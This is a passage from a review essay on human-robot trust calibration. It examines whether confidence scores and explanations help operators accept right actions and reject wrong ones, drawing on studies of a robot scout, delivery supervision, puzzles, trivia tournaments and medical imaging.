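| Right stops accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
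| Wrong stops rejected, out of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 80 |

With the confidence figure, operators trusted the robot more and accepted more of its correct stops. But they also accepted 16 wrong stops instead of 6, so they made fewer correct decisions overall. An operator who accepted every stop without looking at the display would also have scored 80.

This display would look like a success in a study that measured only trust, or only how often people followed the robot. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps people reach a goal such as more accurate decisions.

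The total number of correct decisions can also mislead, because it depends on how often the robot is right. In the example, the figure raised the acceptance of right stops by 10 percentage points and lowered the rejection of wrong stops by 50. If the robot is right with probability p, the share of correct decisions changes by

10p − 50(1 − p)

percentage points. This is positive when p is above 5/6, or about 83%, so the same change in behaviour would look like an improvement with a robot that is right 95% of the time. Accepting a wrong action may also cost far more than rejecting a right one. An experiment on appropriate reliance should therefore report the two rates separately.

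An operator who agrees with a robot may have reached the same conclusion alone, so agreement does not always show reliance. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the system's answer and record whether they change their minds. This isolates the effect of the advice, but the operator of a moving robot rarely has time to answer first.

### A robot scout that reported its confidence

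The clearest evidence for showing doubt comes from an online simulation in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016). Participants searched eight buildings in each of three missions. A robot scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. The participant then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start the search again.

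Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others had one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, so it declared a dangerous building safe. The robot gave only its verdict, added its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or added a list of what its sensors had detected. The percentage showed how confident the robot was in its decision. The sensor list explained the decision, but without a measure of how certain that explanation was.

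The analysis included 140 people. These are the results for the faulty robot, with estimates in the last two rows:

| | Confidence | Sensor reports | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Decisions that matched the robot's advice | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| Correct decisions | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| Successful missions | 97.1% | 93.7% | 52.2% |
| Right advice accepted (estimate) | 96% | 91% | 78% |
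| Wrong advice rejected (estimate) | 72% | 67% | 43% |

The study does not report the two rates in the last rows, but they follow from the other figures if the faulty robot was wrong one time in six, which is the error rate that Wang, Pynadath and Hill give. Let a be the share of right advice that people accepted and r the share of wrong advice that they rejected. Then

matching decisions = 5a/6 + (1 − r)/6

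correct decisions = 5a/6 + r/6

The difference between the two is (2r − 1)/6. With the confidence figure, it is 0.919 − 0.846 = 0.073, so r is about 0.72, which makes a about 0.96. These values are approximate because people who had to restart encountered some buildings again.

Both rates were higher with the confidence figure, as appropriate reliance requires. Participants who saw only the verdict made fewer correct decisions than the 83% they would have made by always following the robot. The type of explanation had a moderate overall effect on correct decisions, with a partial eta squared of 0.07, calculated from the reported test statistic. This measure is the share of variance that an effect explains after setting aside the other effects. It was 0.16 for the interaction between explanation and the robot's ability, which researchers usually call large. The interaction was large because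 the benefit came almost entirely with the faulty robot.

Participants followed the perfect robot's advice in 87.8% of decisions when they saw its confidence and in 93.4% when they saw only the verdict. The difference was not significant, but it suggests a possible drawback of showing confidence, since doubt about correct advice can lead people to reject it.

Participants who saw a confidence figure rated their trust in the faulty robot about as high as their trust in the perfect one (6.15 and 6.18), even though they rejected much of the faulty robot's wrong advice. They also reported understanding how the faulty robot made its decisions, although a percentage does not explain that. Wang, Pynadath and Hill point out that these participants could not have worked out that the camera was the problem. Sensor reports could help with that, but the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly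 on any measure.

### Supervisors who authorised deliveries

The 255 supervisors in the FaMSeC experiment were paid online workers who decided in advance whether to authorise or cancel a truck's delivery. Some saw the outcome score, the solver-quality score or both. These scores measured uncertainty about the result or the planner, not about an explanation.

An accurate figure for the truck's chance of success could raise the supervisor's score in this task, where the payoffs favor sending the truck if that chance is above 0.375. Suppose half the deliveries have a chance of 0.8 and half a chance of 0.2. Sending every truck earns 0 points on average. A supervisor who knows the chances and cancels the risky half, losing 0.25 points on each, earns an average of 0.175 points per delivery overall. If the display showed 0.5 for the risky deliveries, the supervisor would send every truck and the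 gain would disappear. Showing 0.3 instead of 0.2 would do no harm, because both figures are below the threshold.

Israelsen and colleagues write that there is evidence of clear benefits from FaMSeC, and cite earlier publications for the studies with people. Whether supervisors relied on the truck more appropriately depends on how many good deliveries each group authorised and how many bad ones it cancelled. iHLS's *Researchers Reveal Robots’ Self-Assessment Methods*, a news report on related work by the research company Draper and the University of Colorado Boulder, states that people tend to rely more on robots that assess themselves. More reliance is an improvement only on tasks the robot can do.

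### Confidence scores among seven kinds of explanation

Researchers at Georgia Tech compared confidence scores with other kinds of explanation and found weaknesses in the scores. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 online workers to answer questions about short texts with advice from a virtual agent. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. One kind was a table of probabilities for each possible answer, which showed doubt about the output.

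In a 30-item questionnaire, participants rated how well they understood and could use the explanations. Probability tables scored 145 on average, compared with 177 for counterfactual explanations, 172 for similar past cases and 158 for no explanation. They scored significantly lower than each of the other six kinds, by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations. One of these six, which scored 166, also used percentages but presented them as the share of experts who had chosen each answer, so the wording around a number can affect ratings as much as the number does.

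Despite the different ratings, Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy, trust, or acceptance of right or wrong advice. Across all participants, the questionnaire score had a rank correlation of 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy. The study is good evidence that untrained people don't find a probability table explanatory, but it doesn't show that such tables make people rely on a system less wisely.

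The design also made it hard for confidence scores to help. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and when the agent's advice was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. They told participants that a different agent gave each piece of advice, so participants could not learn how reliable any one agent was.

### Recovering from an AI's errors

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* measured both kinds of correct response. In one experiment, 100 science and engineering students solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel from eight options. Twenty worked alone, and 20 saw only an AI's answer. Three other groups of 20 saw the answer with a written explanation, a heatmap of the image areas that influenced it, or a probability for each option, which expressed doubt about the output. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

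When the AI was wrong, participants who saw probabilities rejected its answer and found the correct one in 30 of 80 cases (37.5%), compared with 13 of 80 (16.2%) for those who saw written explanations. But they also accepted slightly fewer of the AI's right answers, 91 of 120 compared with 101. Overall, they solved 121 of 200 puzzles, seven more than the group with written explanations.

The recovery rates did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = .055), and the effect size of 0.06 was modest. An earlier version of the abstract called the advantage of probabilities significant, but the revised paper does not. Also, one AI produced the answers with written explanations and another produced those with probabilities, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of mistakes each model made.

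A second experiment with 80 students used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and gave the opposite result:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Written explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
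| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The group shown written explanations by the AI had the highest rates of both kinds, and it was the only group more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy, so at least one is probably a copying error. The group's advantage in accuracy is still large, and separate pairwise tests support it.

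Participants did not fully use the information in the puzzles' probabilities. The researchers calculated afterwards that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. They did not test the rule on a new group. The result suggests that a system could sometimes use its own uncertainty to decide when to ask the operator, so that the operator would not have to interpret a number.

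### Experts who chose when to use an AI

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied delegation in question answering by running two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and chose which to have on their teams.

In one part of the game, an AI could answer without asking its human teammates, who could mute it for the rest of the game. A wrong answer cost the team points. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active, and teams gained 79% of what perfect foresight would have allowed. But 73% of the mutes came too late. One team muted its AI after the AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was "Christ". An operator deciding whether to leave a robot in autonomous mode faces a similar choice, since the robot's next action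 is still unknown.

In the other part, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs with explanations and scores for confidence in the output, and then chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7%.

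Confidence scores contributed little to this success. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted the reasons players gave for their choices. Players cited confidence scores in only 2.2% of decisions. They were right in 52.3% of those, though this figure rests on few cases. They cited agreement between the AIs (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%) far more often. The recorded choices based on AI agreement were all correct, but when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time.

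When AIs were asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, and another answered "nitrogen", which was correct, with 87%. Each AI's scores might have been reasonable within its own set of answers, but the two AIs' scores weren't on a common scale. An operator who supervises robots from several manufacturers would face the same problem when deciding which robot to check first.

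Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players tended to choose explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. All these findings are observational, so an AI with better explanations may also have received easier questions.

### Studies of intervals, uncertainty maps and limitations

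Three recent studies seem closer to uncertain explanations, but only one told people that an explanation might be unstable.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested interval counterfactuals with 236 online workers who estimated house prices. An ordinary counterfactual might be that the AI's price would be €50,000 lower if the house had 90 square metres, while an interval counterfactual might give a range of 85 to 95 square metres. The range describes which houses would get the lower price and is not an error range, so participants saw no uncertainty about the decision, the output or the explanation.

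Participants' estimates were slightly closer to the true price with interval counterfactuals than with no explanation, by about 0.16 on a standardised scale. Participants also let the AI make the estimate more often, but only when they could see all the details of the house. Röber and colleagues call intervals superior to the other explanations, although the differences between explanation types were not significant. Participants usually made larger errors when they relied on themselves, which suggests that relying on the AI was often sensible. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy and acknowledge that they could not test whether the extra reliance was warranted.

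*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested maps of a model's uncertainty about its output for images of handwritten digits. Each point on a map was an image, marked as uncertain if the model was unsure about it or if a manipulated version could easily fool the model, and as certain otherwise. About half of the 196 participants saw only accuracy figures, and the rest also saw maps for two models. The second group trusted the more certain model more, by about half a standard deviation.

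Adding the map did not significantly increase satisfaction or trust compared with accuracy figures alone. Participants rated the map slightly higher on a separate mistrust scale. The paper calls this difference significant, but its p-value was .070. Participants only gave ratings, so even if they trusted the better model more, they could still have accepted all its mistakes.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to explanation uncertainty. In the study, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the result. Before they started, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change both the prediction and the explanation.

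This warning had a small effect. It changed people's ratings of individual cases compared with a group that saw no examples, though not in every analysis, but it did not reliably change their trust in the system as a whole. The researchers also measured how far trust ratings were from the AI's actual performance. The set of cases people happened to see explained about 31% of the variance in this distance, and the introductory information added about 3%.

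Even a perfect result on this measure would not show that people rely on the system appropriately. Someone who gave every case the same rating could be perfectly calibrated without knowing which cases are wrong, as with the delivery robot's constant figure of 0.6. Participants also never had to accept or reject an assessment. The warning was general, whereas an operator would need to know whether a particular explanation is unstable.

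### Why the results differ

A displayed figure can help only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. The experiments differed greatly in this respect:

| Task | What the figure described | The figure when the system was wrong | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching buildings | The robot's decision | Lower, because its sensors disagreed | Clear improvement with the faulty robot |
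| Questions about texts | The output | Written by the researchers to support the wrong answer | No significant difference |
| Visual puzzles | The output | Often spread over several options | Highest recovery, but not significantly |
| Logic questions | The output | Often very high | No better than the answer alone |
| Trivia | The output | Often as high as for a rival's correct answer | Choices based on it close to chance |

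The pattern fits the idea that people can use confidence when it is informative, but does not prove it, because the tasks, participants and AIs also differed. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (2025) supports the same idea with a simulated robot teleoperation task. People changed their judgements in response to the AI's advice, and the size and direction of the change depended on how well the AI's confidence was calibrated. Pairing people with a poorly calibrated AI made performance worse.

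The study also used a rule that takes the answer of whichever partner is more confident, which works well only if their confidence is well calibrated. Suppose an operator is right 75% of the time and is 75% confident, while the robot is right 60% of the time but always reports 90%. The team would always use the robot's answer and be right 60% of the time, so the operator would do better alone.

The number of possible answers also affects how useful doubt is. In the building search, there were only two choices, so participants who doubted a "safe" verdict could put on the gear. In the puzzles, those who correctly doubted the AI still had to find the right answer among eight options, and people working alone did so only 24.6% of the time. A robot's operator often has an easier choice, because stopping may be safe even if nobody yet knows the best action. On a motorway or in the air, stopping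 can be dangerous, so an operator who doubts the system also needs to know what to do instead.

An explanation can help an operator check an answer only if the operator has the knowledge to do so. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. Written explanations may have suited the logic questions because participants could compare each step with the text. With the visual puzzles, participants first had to translate the words into shapes and positions.

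People also need feedback to learn what a confidence figure means. In the building search, participants found out whether the robot had been right as soon as they entered, so they could learn, for example, to put on the gear whenever confidence was below 75%. In the trivia tournaments, when the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. The skin lesion study did not reveal the correct diagnoses, and participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

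Miscalibrated confidence is especially hard to detect when it concerns an explanation. A delivery robot's operator would need a separate test of the robot's software to learn that the reasons it gives with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time.

Expertise can help people recognise a wrong answer, but it can also make them too sure of their own. In a separate puzzle experiment by the same researchers as the logic study, when the AI disagreed with people's first answers, those least confident in their answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. In the trivia tournaments, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this. An operator with a false theory about why a robot stopped might likewise accept a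 doubtful explanation because it fits that theory.

Time pressure could change all these results, but none of the experiments compared the same display with and without a deadline. The simulated scout waited while participants read its report. A safety driver in traffic cannot read three sentences about sensors, and even CW-Net's drivers needed time to interpret its percentages. A confidence figure is quicker to read than a list of observations, so it might have an advantage under time pressure that the building search did not test.

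### From crowd workers to trained operators

Most participants in these studies were online workers or students. In the building search, only four of the 140 participants had worked with an automated teammate such as a robot, and three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. Their mistakes could lose them time in a simulation, whereas an operator's mistake can injure someone. Trained operators also know what a robot normally does and may notice a problem before the display shows any uncertainty.

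Some results should carry over to trained operators better than others. Training can teach operators what a percentage refers to, so the low ratings for probability tables may not be a good guide to how trained operators would rate them. But if confidence is just as high for wrong actions as for right ones, training cannot make the figure informative, and even an experienced operator can learn only to ignore it.

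Being good at the task doesn't guarantee using the system well either. In the trivia tournaments, teams of middling strength struck the best balance between overusing and underusing the AIs, while one strong team relied on them too little and one weak team relied on them too much. Nine teams are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that expert operators will use a confidence figure well.

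The largest difference may be how often the system fails. In these experiments, the AI was often wrong, because researchers need enough errors to study. A robot in regular service may make far fewer. Suppose a display marks 80% of wrong actions as doubtful, but also 5% of right ones. Over 1,000 actions, the results would be:

| Wrong actions | Wrong and marked | Right but marked | Share of marks that are justified |
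|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 134 | 42 | 76% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |

The first row has about the same error rate as the faulty scout, and an operator who acted on every mark there would usually be right. In the last row, the same display would interrupt the operator needlessly about 62 times for each wrong action it caught. Operators would probably start to ignore it, which would be reasonable unless a missed error would do great harm. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore make a display look more useful than it will be in daily work.

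Trained operators also use a system for months, while the building search lasted at most about 90 minutes and the trivia sessions about two hours. Over a longer period, they could learn the robot's weaknesses or stop looking at a figure that rarely changes. An employer could give them more practice with errors in a simulator, where instructors can make the robot fail as often as they like and then reveal the right action and the true cause. But operators who have trained with one error in six may intervene too often when the real robot fails once in a thousand actions, so the training would also have to include long periods without errors.
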